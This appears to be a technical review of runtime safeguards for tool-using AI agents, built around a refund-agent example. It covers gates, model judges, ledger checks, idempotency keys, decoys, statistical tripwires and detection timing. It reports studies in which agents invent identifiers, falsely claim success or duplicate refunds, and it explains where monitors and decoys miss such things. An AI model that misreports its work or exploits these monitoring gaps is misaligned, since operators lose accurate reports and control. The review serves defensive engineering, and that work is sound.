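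*Jev-Guard* (2026) compares a guard built on an editable tree of policies with a separate model judge, each backed by explicit rules about the task's scope. Neither guard let an attacker fully reach a goal in 64 tasks with planted instructions. On 64 normal tasks, the agent completed 57 with the judge and 51 with the policy tree. The judge refused three actions on those tasks, while the policy tree refused 25. The judge was slower, taking 4.8 seconds to review each task, compared with 1.3 for the policy tree. The difference of six completed tasks is small, and the policy tree is not a set of plain coded rules, but the result is evidence against any general claim that judges are more likely than other guards to block legitimate actions.

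A judge can also be applied to policies that need legal interpretation or human judgment. Reddy and colleagues exclude these policies and limit their method to rules that the current data can settle. However, a judge can fail on such policies unpredictably, as Ray's judges did when they blocked most legitimate instructions.

A coded rule makes the same mistake every time, so a team that audits its blocked calls can find a bad rule and fix it. Reddy and colleagues checked every call their rules blocked against the benchmark's correct solution. The rule for cancellations was right all 161 times it blocked a call. The rule that required the agent to read a record before changing it was right 70 times out of 90, and the rule for baggage was right only 2 times out of 42.

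A mistake in a coded rule can stop the agent from working at all. Yu and colleagues had a model translate written policies into coded rules. "Authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool, including the two lookup tools that authenticate the user, so no conversation could start. Their compiler therefore checks each rule against the tool descriptions, without using a model. It repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the retail ones. With the resulting rules in force, the share of data-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline agent and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retail agent. The airline agent also made fewer data-changing calls overall, 116 instead of 353, but completed at least as many tasks.

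Even a correct rule can block legitimate actions. In a simulated bank, Yu and colleagues allowed payments only to payees whom the user had named or paid before. The rule stopped every payment to an attacker's account, but it also blocked payment of a genuine bill because the payee's account number appeared only in the bill. Without attacks, task completion fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, though the size of that drop is uncertain because there were only 16 tasks.

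Coded gates suit the refund agent's amount, identity, order-total and hourly rules. A judge could review what those rules don't cover, such as whether a request seems fraudulent. The judge should be able to hold a refund that the coded gates allow, but never release one they block.

### What happens after a block

Whether blocking an action helps depends on what the agent does next, and the results of two studies seem to conflict. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports that blocking seldom led to safe, completed tasks in the experiment from the survey by Dantas and colleagues. Reddy and colleagues found that blocking raised task success.

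| | Sah and colleagues | Reddy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's model | GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B | GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 |
| Benchmark | τ-bench, 50 airline and 115 retail tasks | τ²-bench (its successor), 50 airline tasks |
| What checks the call | The same model, prompted as a verifier | Four coded gates that read the database |
| After a rejection | Up to three attempts, then the last proposal runs | The call does not run, and the agent gets a reason |
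| Airline success, unchecked and checked | 22.7% and 23.3% (GPT-OSS-20B); 28.7% and 25.3% (GLM-4-9B) | 29.6% and 42.0% (GPT-4o-mini); 61.2% and 71.6% (GPT-5.2) |

Sah and colleagues' figures for checked agents come from a verifier that had the policy in its prompt. The verifier intercepted 94.1% of the non-compliant calls that GPT-OSS-20B proposed in retail tasks. The paper's introduction describes this as a share of episodes, but its results section defines it as a share of proposed calls. In every setting, agents completed at most 5.3% of tasks without a violation. Checked agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as unchecked ones, which is the "tax" in the paper's title.

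Reddy and colleagues repeated the GPT-4o-mini test with new random seeds and three times as many runs, and the success rate again rose by about 12 percentage points, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, solving 26% of tasks in all five attempts, up from 8%. In the first GPT-4o-mini test, 25 of the 31 additional successes came from the 26 tasks where a gate blocked an action. The GPT-5.2 result has not been replicated, and its margin of error almost includes zero effect.

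The most likely explanation for the difference is that the two studies involved different kinds of violation. Reddy and colleagues' gates block changes that would leave the database wrong, and the benchmark scores the final database. An agent that makes a forbidden cancellation usually fails the task, so blocking the cancellation gives it another chance. In Sah and colleagues' runs, agents often reached the right final state by an improper route, such as acting without the customer's confirmation. Blocking that route turns a success into a failure unless the agent can find the proper one.

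The low recovery rate that Sah and colleagues report partly reflects how seldom their agents succeeded at all, with or without a verifier, and partly the runs that had tool errors as well as rejections. Their measure of recovery is simply the share of runs with an intervention that ended in success. Runs with a rejection but no tool error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with neither and 7.7% for runs with both. For GPT-OSS-20B, the paper's finding of almost no recovery from safety rejections in retail is based on three cases.

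The turn limits, 15 for GPT-OSS-20B and 30 for GLM-4-9B, only partly explain the low success rates. In a separate retail test with GPT-OSS-20B, doubling the limit from 15 to 30 turns raised success from 3.2% to 5.2%, and raising it further, up to 80, brought no more improvement. When the verifier rejected three proposals in a row, it gave the same reason each time, so the agent was stuck and more attempts would probably not have helped.

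Reddy and colleagues also saw this on one task, where the agent kept running into the same rejection from the gate and failed all five attempts. Their gates also gave no benefit in a simulated shop whose tools already refused forbidden changes. Successful runs there fell from 40 to 37 out of 64, partly because a faulty gate blocked corrected calls that the tool would have accepted.

### Rules that pass on invented facts

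More than 93% of GPT-OSS-20B's safety failures in retail were what Sah and colleagues call integrity leaks, in which the agent supplies a customer or order identifier it made up. In one run, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent invented them. The simulated lookup tool accepted the invented details, and the benchmark counted the task as a success. The run would also have passed a rule that requires a customer lookup before any change, because the lookup had taken place.

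The verifier must have approved most of the calls that caused these failures. Even with the policy in its prompt, GPT-OSS-20B completed 20.9% of retail tasks with a violation, yet only 28 of all 1,980 checked runs reached a third rejection, after which the call would run anyway. The verifier read the text of the conversation and had no independent record to compare it with.

Sah and colleagues proposed, but did not test, a gate that rejects any identifier that does not appear in an earlier tool result. Yu and colleagues' gate similarly takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the model's own statements.

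A customer can still get past the gate by lying. In one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, the customer lies about a booking to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents whose gate read the booking from the database handled the task correctly in all 16 runs, while agents without gates did so in at most one of 16.

A gate that relies on tool results can also approve the wrong action. If a lookup tool accepts invented details, it returns a real customer number for the wrong person, and that number would pass the proposed test. The shop's gate should therefore take the customer's identity from the harness's login record and the amount paid from the order record. The harness can fill in the customer number from the login, so the refund tool does not need it as an argument.

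## Checks after an action has run

Even with perfect facts, a gate can only check a refund call before the payment system acts on it. The call might return "success" without moving any money, or it might refund the mug and also cancel the rest of the order. It might time out, and the agent might send it again while the payment system is still working on the first request. Refunds that bypass the gate can also push the total over a limit, even if every gated call stayed within it. To find these faults, software has to check the shop's systems after the call.

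### The agent's word

The easiest check is to trust the agent's closing message, but that message can be false. In one example from *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), an airline agent confirms a $686 refund that the database has no record of. Among the paper's 1,730 failed runs of τ²-bench, agents falsely claimed success in nearly half of the airline and retail failures. The share was 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Telecom is only one domain, so something other than the customer's check may explain the difference.

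A second model that reads the transcript helps little. Advani tested how well five models, acting as judges, separated false successes from real ones. The best scored 0.64, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and giving the judges the full task specification did not raise that score. Confident closing language misled them. A simple classifier based on word frequencies did much better. When it flagged 10% of runs for review, it found 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. However, half of the classifier's flags were false alarms. For high-stakes uses, Advani recommends comparing the run with the actual state.

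Judges can do better when they have one specific claim to check against the tool calls. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a judge caught an agent whose email promised an attached handbook when the tool call had no attachment.

### Reading the state back

The harness reads an action back by querying the system of record, the system whose data the shop treats as authoritative. For refunds, this is the payment provider's ledger. If the ledger has no entry for a refund, the refund did not happen, even if the tool reported success.

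*RetryBench* (2026) lists three explanations for an empty ledger after a timeout: the call failed, it is still running, or it finished but the result isn't visible yet. A retry is right in the first case but creates a duplicate in the other two.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how agents handle this. Li built six simulated services, injected faults, and compared each run with a ledger of everything that had actually taken effect. The table gives the results for six frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

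| What happened to the request | What the agent saw | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| It took effect, but the reply got lost | A timeout | 0.5% |
| It took effect 90 seconds later | A timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | Success | 74% |

The models handled lost replies well because they checked the state before retrying. This check failed when the original request was still in flight, because its effect was not yet visible. The agents had also been explicitly instructed to perform every action exactly once. In a matched test on six models, duplicates from late requests rose from 58% to 71% without that instruction.

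Li proves that reading back cannot solve the problem of late requests. A request that times out may never run, or it may run after a long delay. Until it runs, every read returns the same answer in both cases. An agent that reliably finishes the task in the first case must resend the request at some point. If the delay in the second case lasts past that point, the agent resends the request there too, and the action happens twice.

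According to the proof, the only solution is to know the longest possible delay and wait that long before reading. When requests always took 90 seconds to land, 99% of runs with a two-minute wait had no duplicate or missing action. When the delay ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, that figure was only 84% even with a one-hour wait, and the average run took 50 minutes.

An idempotency key, which is a label attached to a request, works better. The service carries out a request with a given key at most once and answers any repeat with the original result. When Li let every write accept a key, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or made up a new one for the retry, so the harness, not the agent, should assign the key.

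Someone still has to decide what counts as a repeat. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) computes the key from selected arguments and, by default, returns the first result for any repeat within 24 hours. If the shop built its key from the order number and the amount, a customer with two broken $40 mugs could not get the second refund until the next day.

Agents can duplicate more writes when they have an unreliable way to read the state than when they have none. In Li's tests, they duplicated 31% of ordinary writes when the read path lagged behind, but 13% when there was no read path, because then they usually asked a human operator. The remedy in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), a wrapper that checks the state before a retry, can also increase duplicates. When Li's version sent GPT-6 Sol a message that it would verify any retry, the model asked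 the operator less often, and its duplicates from late requests rose from 50% to 71%.

### A duplicated refund in the ledger

Suppose the refund tool doesn't accept a key. A customer paid $200 for an order that included a $40 mug. The mug arrived broken, and the shop hasn't refunded anything yet.

1. The harness reads the order's refunded total, $0, and sends a $40 refund.
2. The call times out while the payment system is still working on it.
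3. The harness reads the total again and finds $0, so the agent proposes the refund a second time.
4. The gate allows it. Each refund is under the limit, and $80 is less than the customer paid.
5. Both refunds go through before the second call returns.
6. The harness reads the total once more and finds $80.

The change doesn't match the $40 refund, so the ledger rule fails:

refunded_after − refunded_before = 80 − 0 = 80 ≠ 40

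None of the shop's other four rules would have caught this, and the ledger rule can miss it too. If the first refund goes through a minute after the harness takes its final reading, that reading is $40 and the rule passes.

The shop therefore also needs reconciliation, a later comparison of totals from independent records. Each night it can compare the ledger with its list of intended refunds, counting a retry and its original as one. For this order, the ledger shows $80 and the list shows $40. Reconciliation can also test the gate. If the gate's counter shows 58 refunds in an hour and the payment provider's statement shows 63, either five refunds bypassed the gate or the counter is wrong.

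Comparing an order's refund total before and after an action can produce false alarms. If the agent refunds $40 and another conversation refunds $25 on the same order between the two readings, the total changes by $65 and the check fails although nothing is wrong. Locking the order between readings or matching individual ledger entries instead of totals prevents this.

The ledger rule checks only one number, so it would not detect that the refund had also canceled the order. To catch that, the harness can compare the whole order record before and after the refund and allow changes only in the refund fields. It can't do this for every system the shop runs, so side effects in the systems it doesn't compare will go undetected.

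### Evidence before "done"

The harness can also keep a task open until certain evidence exists. Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, which argues that developers should enforce safety in the harness instead of relying on the model's training. The preventive half of their contract blocks dangerous actions, and the evidential half requires proof that the right actions happened.

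They call evidence hard if a deterministic program can check it against some outside reference without access to the model's internal state. A ledger entry is hard evidence, while the model's statement that it issued a refund is soft. For a bug fix, their completion rule is

exists(commit) && test_exit_code(commit) == 0 && diff(commit) is non-empty

In words, there is a saved change, the tests pass on it, and it changes something.

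Ng and colleagues support the preventive half with 52 public incidents, 40 of which they judged fully preventable by a working harness. That number is probably too high, because they made these judgments in hindsight and favor the conclusion. For the evidential half, they collected 32 cases, one of them disputed, in which a system falsely claimed success, and they named a check that would have exposed each. They also found that 11 of 12 public agent systems record tool outputs, but only two document a rule that requires evidence before completion, and one of those is a benchmark. This shows a gap in practice, but none of the evidence comes from testing the gate itself.

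In the example from Ng and colleagues, a patch that adds one comment satisfies the completion rule if the tests already passed before the agent started. They claim that a patch written to steal data could not produce a valid test run, but a patch could fix the bug, pass every test and still steal data. Their example also lets the agent write to the test directories, so the harness should run the tests from a copy that the agent cannot change. They acknowledge that unreliable tests lead to wrong gate decisions.

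Some tasks have no checkable standard of completion. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* leaves these tasks outside the contract and requires a person to approve any action in them that isn't safe to repeat. It also describes writing the completion rules as one-time work, which seems optimistic for a shop whose tools and policies change. The shop's rule could require exactly one ledger entry with the right order and amount, since a rule requiring at least one would accept the duplicated mug refund.

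An experiment on a related check gives modest support. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, made tools fail in 2,100 runs by four agents. They then added a monitor that steps in after errors and uses code to check an answer's figures against the tool outputs before accepting it. The share of correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and the share of confident false answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. An early version of the monitor had a model judge the answers instead, and rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones.

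Checking an agent's report against tool outputs fails when the outputs are incomplete. In one run, a tool returned half the rows in a file, and the agent reported revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. Adding up the same rows again would still give $32,000. The check needs information from outside the run, such as the number of rows the file should contain.

### When a check fails

The harness can respond to a failed postcondition by undoing the action, compensating for it, quarantining its results or escalating to a person.

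In classical planning theory, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the state before it (*POLAR*, 2026). A coding agent's file edits are usually reversible, but a duplicate refund isn't, because even if the shop charges the $40 back, the customer has still seen both transactions. Li still counts a reversed duplicate as a duplicate because "a refunded double charge was still charged."

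Charging the $40 back is compensation, a second action that offsets the first. The idea comes from sagas, a database technique that splits a long transaction into steps and pairs each with an operation that offsets it. If a later step fails, the software runs the offsetting operations for the completed steps in reverse order. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) warns against having a model choose the offsetting operation and its inputs, as one earlier system does, because the model can invent them. Developers can avoid this by defining a tool's offsetting operation when they write the tool.

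*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) treats permission for an action as implicitly including permission to compensate for it, while *Agent libOS* (2026) requires separate authorization. The stricter rule suits the shop because reversing a refund means charging a customer's card, which the refund agent otherwise can't do, and a false alarm could take money from someone who had received the right amount.

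Quarantine keeps a doubtful result from spreading while someone finds out what happened. In the data leakage evaluation, an agent treated an unconfirmed flight booking as complete and created two calendar events marked "confirmed." A harness with quarantine would have held the calendar calls until the booking was confirmed. The shop can similarly freeze refunds on an order whose ledger doesn't balance.

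If the harness escalates to a person, it should show them the ledger entries and the failed rule, because the agent's summary may hide the problem. In 90% of Li's runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

### Actions that nobody can undo

If the agent emails one customer's address to another, a later check can start a notification to the person affected, but it cannot undo the disclosure. Ng and colleagues concede the same limit for destructive actions. Their evidence rule would reject a false claim of success, but only a permission, sandbox or human approval in place before the action could have prevented the damage.

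Irreversible actions should therefore be checked before they run, under stricter conditions than other actions. The five-plane architecture sorts actions in advance into compensable, partly compensable and non-compensable, and requires explicit authorization for the last group. The shop should not rely on the model to be more careful with irreversible actions. After an ambiguous error, Li's agents repeated irreversible writes without checking in 9.6% of runs and reversible ones in 6.3%. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that agents take more care when a write is irreversible.

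A delay can make some of these actions reversible for a while. If outgoing email waits in a queue for ten minutes, the harness can check the recipient and contents and delete a bad message before anyone receives it.

### What an audit can guarantee

An action can have exactly the declared effect and still be the wrong decision. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) address this problem in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, for agents that verify applicants' identities for a consumer credit product. An applicant might plant an instruction in a document to sway the model. The system removes free text and personal details before the model reads anything, but a crafted value in a permitted field can still get through.

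They propose a check, D, for use in audits. It rebuilds the factors behind a decision from the recorded evidence and compares them with the factors that the applied policy entails:

D flags case c if rebuilt_factors(c) ≠ policy_factors(c)

Under their proposition, D is guaranteed to flag a case if a planted value makes the outcome differ from what the policy entails, but does not flag it if the outcome stays consistent with the policy.

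Suppose the shop's policy grants refunds within 30 days for goods that arrive broken. If planted text persuades the agent to refund a 90-day-old order, the rebuilt factors cannot match the policy, and D flags the refund. But if a customer falsely reports that a new mug arrived broken, D does not flag the refund, because the factors match the policy.

The guarantee assumes that every tool and model call passes through the recorded path, that the records contain every field the check needs, that the stored policy is correct, and that nobody can alter the log. The proof also assumes that a wrong outcome leaves wrong factors in the record. In Guda and colleagues' algorithm, the step that records the factors can call the model, so a manipulated model might record acceptable factors for an unacceptable decision. Rebuilding the factors from tool results would reduce this risk. Even then, as *From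 Agent Traces to Trust* points out, a tool output can influence a decision without justifying it.

D would also have missed the most consequential failure that Guda and colleagues report from their deployment. The compliance team had dropped an extra verification step for applicants above a certain credit score, but the new policy was still awaiting sign-off, and the agent kept requiring the step. Its decisions matched the policy version it was applying, so D would have had nothing to flag. An internal audit found the problem after the system's monitoring missed it. Guda and colleagues now suggest sending affected cases to a person whenever a newer policy is awaiting approval.

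## Tripwires: rules, statistics and decoys that raise an alert

Gates, ledger checks and audits all compare an agent's actions with written rules. If the shop's refunds rise by half overnight but each refund satisfies every rule, these checks all pass. A tripwire can catch the rise because it is triggered by signs that something may be wrong.

Four kinds of tripwire are common:

| Kind | Input | Trigger | Typical error |
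|---|---|---|---|
| Hard condition | Tool calls and the gate's decisions | The agent calls a forbidden tool, or keeps retrying a blocked call | Fires on harmless repetition; misses small variations |
| Statistical limit | Counts per hour or per action | A count or running total passes a limit | Fires on an unusual but honest day; misses slow drift |
| Predictive monitor | The current state and many recorded runs | The estimated chance of staying safe falls too low | Fires on runs that would have ended well |
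| Decoy | Any use of a planted item | The agent touches it | Fires on an innocent touch; silent wherever nobody planted one |

### Hard conditions

A hard condition fires on one definite event. The refund agent has no reason to delete customer records, so a single attempt to call a deletion tool warrants an alert, even if the gate blocks it. Repeated attempts at a blocked call also warrant an alert. A single blocked $150 refund shows that the gate works, but six in a row suggest that the agent is stuck or following an instruction somebody planted in a message.

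*The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (Modgil, 2026) describes a tripwire for coding agents that fires when an agent makes the same call with the same arguments at least three times within five actions and at least two errors occur. Without the error condition, it would also fire on an agent that was only checking whether a slow refund had cleared.

Exact rules miss small variations. A rule that flags identical repeated calls won't catch an agent that lowers the refund by a cent each time. In *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026), an exact-match check on bank account numbers missed five attacks because Llama 3.3 sometimes put spaces in the numbers. Removing the spaces before the comparison would close that gap, but only if someone anticipates the variation.

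### Statistical limits

The shop normally issues about 30 refunds an hour and caps them at 60. A rise to 45 that lasts all day would never reach the cap, though it could mean hundreds of wrong refunds. A cumulative-sum detector, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, catches this by adding up small excesses over time:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 35)

Here xₜ is the number of refunds in hour t, and 35 is the usual 30 plus an allowance of 5 for ordinary variation. The sum never goes below zero, so a quiet night doesn't build up credit for a bad morning. Suppose the shop sets the alert at 40:

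| Hour | Refunds | Excess over 35 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | −6 | 0 |
| 2 | 38 | +3 | 3 |
| 3 | 31 | −4 | 0 |
| 4 | 44 | +9 | 9 |
| 5 | 47 | +12 | 21 |
| 6 | 43 | +8 | 29 |
| 7 | 48 | +13 | 42: alert |

The alert comes in the fourth hour of the rise, although no single hour comes near the cap. One busy hour alone would not trigger it. An hour with 50 refunds adds 15 to the sum, and three normal hours bring it back to zero.

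The allowance and the alert level both involve a trade-off. An alert level of 20 would have alerted the shop two hours earlier, but it would also cause more false alarms. With an allowance of 5, a fault that adds four wrong refunds an hour could continue for days without an alert. If refunds follow a daily pattern, the detector also needs separate baselines for busy and quiet hours.

Statistics can also cover the order of calls. Rassul and Rashid describe TraceAegis, a system that learns the usual sequences of tool calls and flags unusual ones, though it needs human-labeled training data. For the shop, a simple version would count how often a refund directly follows a login, with no order lookup in between.

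### Predictive monitors

A predictive monitor estimates how likely a run is to become unsafe. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) builds one from recorded runs. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, and each combination of answers is a state. Software counts how often the agent moved from each state to each other state. From these counts it calculates the probability that a run in the current state will never reach an unsafe one, and raises an alert if that probability falls below a threshold.

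Suppose the shop's records show that the agent resends a refund after 20% of timeouts, and that 60% of those repeats end in a double refund. The chance of a double refund after a timeout is 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%, so the chance of avoiding one is 88%. If an alert goes out whenever the chance of avoiding a double refund falls below 90%, it goes out at the timeout, before the agent resends anything.

A small sample may not contain rare moves, so ProbGuard's basic method adds one to the count of every possible move. If the records contain 20 timeouts and three states could follow, an unobserved move gets a probability of (0 + 1) / (20 + 3), or about 4%, instead of zero.

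Wang and Wei tested the monitor on seven simulated driving scenarios that ended in a collision or a traffic violation, and on safe drives to count false alarms. The driving system, Apollo, contains no language model.

| Alert when the chance of staying safe falls below | Warning time before the violation | Safe drives flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.01 to 15.84 s | 0% |
| 50% | 0.01 to 23.02 s | 75% |
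| 70% | 0.77 to 38.66 s | 100% |

At the only threshold without false alarms, the monitor warned less than a second ahead in three of the seven scenarios. The paper's abstract reports warnings up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but at the threshold that produced this figure, the monitor flagged every safe drive.

The household test did use a language model, GPT-4o-mini. Without a monitor, the agent behaved unsafely in 40.63% of tasks and completed 59.38%. When the monitor stopped every run whose chance of staying safe fell below 90%, unsafe behavior fell to 2.60%, but the agent completed only 10.42% of tasks. Adding a warning to the agent's prompt worked better overall: the agent behaved unsafely in 14.07% of tasks and completed 47.74%. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues cite this 65% reduction in unsafe behavior as the main result for runtime monitoring, but they caution that such guarantees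 cover only single steps or short horizons.

Each household model used 30 recorded runs, but Wang and Wei calculate that a formal guarantee on its accuracy would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs. The method also assumes that the next state depends only on the current one, so if the facts chosen to describe a state leave out the number of retries, the monitor gives the same estimate after the fifth timeout as after the first. Replacing the agent's model or rewriting its prompt would also make the old counts unreliable.

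### Decoys

A decoy is an item that no legitimate task needs, so any use of it is suspicious. Security engineers call a planted piece of data a honeytoken. *PHANTOM* (2026) credits Spitzner with formalizing the idea. Spitzner listed fake user accounts, files, database records and credentials. The shop could add a record for a customer who doesn't exist, a payment key that gives no access, or a fake tool for exporting all customer data, which only returns an error.

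Supporters of decoys expect almost no false alarms, because nothing legitimate should touch a decoy. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), which presents a detector that uses decoy tools, claims "one hundred percent precision" for calls to them. Rassul and Rashid's results seem to support this. They ran 97 ordinary tasks five times each on GPT-4o-mini, with decoy tools, decoy credentials and lists of approved values in place, and had no false alarms in 485 runs.

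Zero false alarms in 485 runs is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate extends to 0.79%, or 79 in every 10,000 runs. That interval treats the five runs of each task as independent. If each task counts only once, zero false alarms in 97 tasks is compatible with a rate of nearly 4%.

In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) gave a legitimate agent the correct key to a database in its instructions. The agent found a planted key while looking around, used that one instead, and lost its access. In another run, a legitimate agent saw the planted key and left it alone. These were single runs with small models, but one counterexample is enough to refute a claim of perfection. Ghifiardi calls the use of bait "high-signal but not conclusive."

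The refund agent could touch a decoy just as innocently. If a customer reports that a whole batch of mugs was cracked, the agent may search for every order that contained one, and the results will include the fake customer's order. The shop can allow for this by grading the alert. A decoy that appears in a broad search is weak evidence, a lookup of that one record by its number is stronger, and a refund to the fake customer is stronger still.

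Some decoys raise more false alerts than others. Zeltser, in *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions*, considers planted web links the noisiest, because people click on them and indexing software fetches any link it finds. *Honeypots for AI Agents*, an essay by a network security engineer, warns that a well-behaved agent may read credential files to gather context. The detector in *Beyond Pattern Matching* has a second mode that fires when a decoy's name appears in the input, so an engineer's question about the decoy could set it off.

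A design in *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) avoids some of these accidents. The software that runs the tools holds the real credentials, and only decoys appear in the text the model reads. Legitimate tool use then never needs a decoy, so a decoy in the agent's output is good evidence of a leak.

Coverage is a bigger limitation than false alarms. Rassul and Rashid's decoy credentials never fired in the standard tests, because the agents had no reason to open the files that held them. With GPT-4o-mini, the decoy tools fired 15 times and the lists of approved values 120 times, so most of the detection didn't come from decoys. Ghifiardi's first attacking agent found a real key that the test system had exposed, and it ignored every decoy around the key.

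Ghifiardi then replaced the real key with a decoy, which the attacker used in 19 of 20 sessions. No data got out in any of them, but none got out in 20 sessions where Ghifiardi had removed the real key without adding a decoy either. Removing the real key therefore prevented the data loss, and the decoy added a fast, specific alert.

Some alerts also arrive late. According to Zeltser, the alert from a decoy key for Amazon's cloud can take 2 to 30 minutes, and the refund agent makes about 2,000 calls in half an hour.

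### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate tripwire produces mostly false alerts if harmful calls are rare. Suppose one of the shop's 100,000 daily calls is harmful, and a detector catches 90% of harmful calls and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. On an average day:

- real alerts: 1 × 0.9 = 0.9
- false alerts: 99,999 × 0.001 ≈ 100
- share of alerts that are real: 0.9 / (0.9 + 100) ≈ 0.9%

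A better detection rate would hardly change this. Even if the detector caught every harmful call, only one in 101 of the shop's alerts would be real. Reducing false alarms would help much more, but the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in a thousand to about nine in a million for half of the alerts to be real. Few detectors are that good, and reviewers who see a hundred false alerts for each real one will probably stop reading alerts carefully.

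The shop can do better by changing what happens to the alerts. The figures in this table are assumptions, chosen to show how each measure works:

| Measure | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 100 | 0.9% |
| Severity tiers: only urgent alerts go straight to a person | 0.72 | 5 | 13% |
| Grouping: one alert per conversation | 0.9 | 20 | 4% |
| Second check on every alert | 0.81 | 5 | 14% |
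| Grouping and a second check | 0.81 | 1 | 45% |

Severity tiers sort alerts by how much damage the call could do. The table assumes that the urgent tier contains 80% of the real alerts and 5% of the false ones. The rest, including one real alert every five or six days, wait for a daily review. Tiers therefore help only if the shop can judge severity well. If the harmful call is one of many small refunds, its alert waits for the daily review.

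Grouping helps when false alerts come in bursts, for example when one looping conversation sets off the same tripwire ten times. The table assumes that the 100 false alerts come from 20 conversations. If each alert came from a different conversation, grouping would make no difference.

The second check in the table passes 5% of false alerts and 90% of real ones, so the shop now catches 81% of harmful calls instead of 90%. The second check has to fail for different reasons than the first detector. A model that reads the same conversation may flag the same honest customers, whereas looking at the ledger or the order record adds new information.

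### Whether the alert comes in time

An alert about a refund is most useful before the next refund goes out. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) measures when detectors fire as well as whether they do. Its benchmark has 9,429 trajectories, or step-by-step records of coding agents at work, and marks the step at which each rogue agent first does something unauthorized. Language models wrote the trajectories from 127 patterns of misconduct, such as stealing data, gaining extra permissions and destroying files. The team drew these patterns from production systems, security databases and reported failures.

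If r is the first rogue step and d is the step at which the detector first fires, the two main measures are:

- **Early intervention rate:** among the rogue runs that the detector flagged, the share with r ≤ d ≤ r + 3.
- **Intervention gap:** the average of d − r over the same runs.

Suppose an agent goes rogue at step 8. An alert at step 9 counts as early and has a gap of +1. An alert at step 3 has a gap of −5 and earns no credit, because the agent had done nothing wrong yet.

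Felicia and colleagues tested four detectors on 108 rogue and 108 clean runs that had played no part in developing them:

| Detector | Rogue runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Early intervention rate | Intervention gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 0.23 | −5.0 steps |
| 23 categories of behavioral limits | 24.1% | 25.0% | 0.08 | −5.3 steps |
| Model judge (GPT-4.1-mini) | 95.4% | 5.6% | 0.89 | −0.4 steps |
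| Text patterns first, judge for unclear steps | 75.9% | 44.4% | 0.40 | −2.7 steps |

The 847 patterns had an early intervention rate of 0.23, no better than the 0.24 a detector would get by flagging every run at a random step. They flagged 86% of rogue runs, but usually because something harmless had matched a pattern several steps before the agent misbehaved. They therefore flagged only about 20% of all rogue runs in time (0.86 × 0.23), compared with 85% for the judge.

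Felicia and colleagues also estimate the share of tokens in the rogue part of a run that an alert would have prevented. The estimate was 91% for the judge and 79% for the patterns. The 79% overstates how well the patterns did, because most of their alerts came too early and the calculation leaves those out.

Felicia and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude from these results that pattern-based monitors as a class are unsuited to real-time oversight. They tested one collection of general security patterns that look for suspicious text anywhere in a run. The shop's order-total rule, by contrast, compares a specific call with a specific record and flags the exact call that breaks it. The trajectories are also cleaner than real logs, which may have made the judge's task easier.

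The combined detector sent a step to its second check, the judge, only when the text patterns gave an unclear result, so the judge never reviewed many of the steps that the patterns had misclassified with high confidence. In the shop, the second check should review every alert that the first detector raises.

The judge had more trouble with subtle violations. Its early intervention rate was 1.00 for destructive actions but 0.72 for agents that gave themselves extra permissions, with about 18 runs in each category. Its alerts are also less reliable when harm is rare. In the benchmark's larger test set, 8.1% of runs are rogue, and at that rate 60% of the judge's alerts would be real, compared with 9% for the patterns. If one in 10,000 of the shop's conversations were harmful, the judge would raise nearly 590 false alarms for each real one.

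### When nobody agrees on the right moment

StepShield's annotators agreed well on where each agent went rogue (0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), since sending data to an outside server happens at a clear moment. Many failing runs have no such moment. A coding agent may try one unsuccessful fix after another, and a person watching would want to step in at some point, but it isn't obvious when.

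Modgil tried several ways to find that point. One program scored how frustrated a human developer would be in the agent's place, on a scale from 0 to 1, and called for a pause whenever the score was 0.7 or higher. In all five recorded runs, the score passed 0.7 and stayed above it until the end. Triggers of this type fired on 39% to 83% of all actions, too often to help much in deciding when to interrupt a run. Modgil calls this problem the State Saturation Trap.

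Modgil first said the cause was that the agents showed no sign of recovering, but later withdrew that explanation. The score was supposed to fade over time, but in the replays the program received a time of zero seconds between actions, so it never did. No rule could lower the score either. The firing rates are still correct, but they reflect how the monitoring program worked rather than how the agents behaved.

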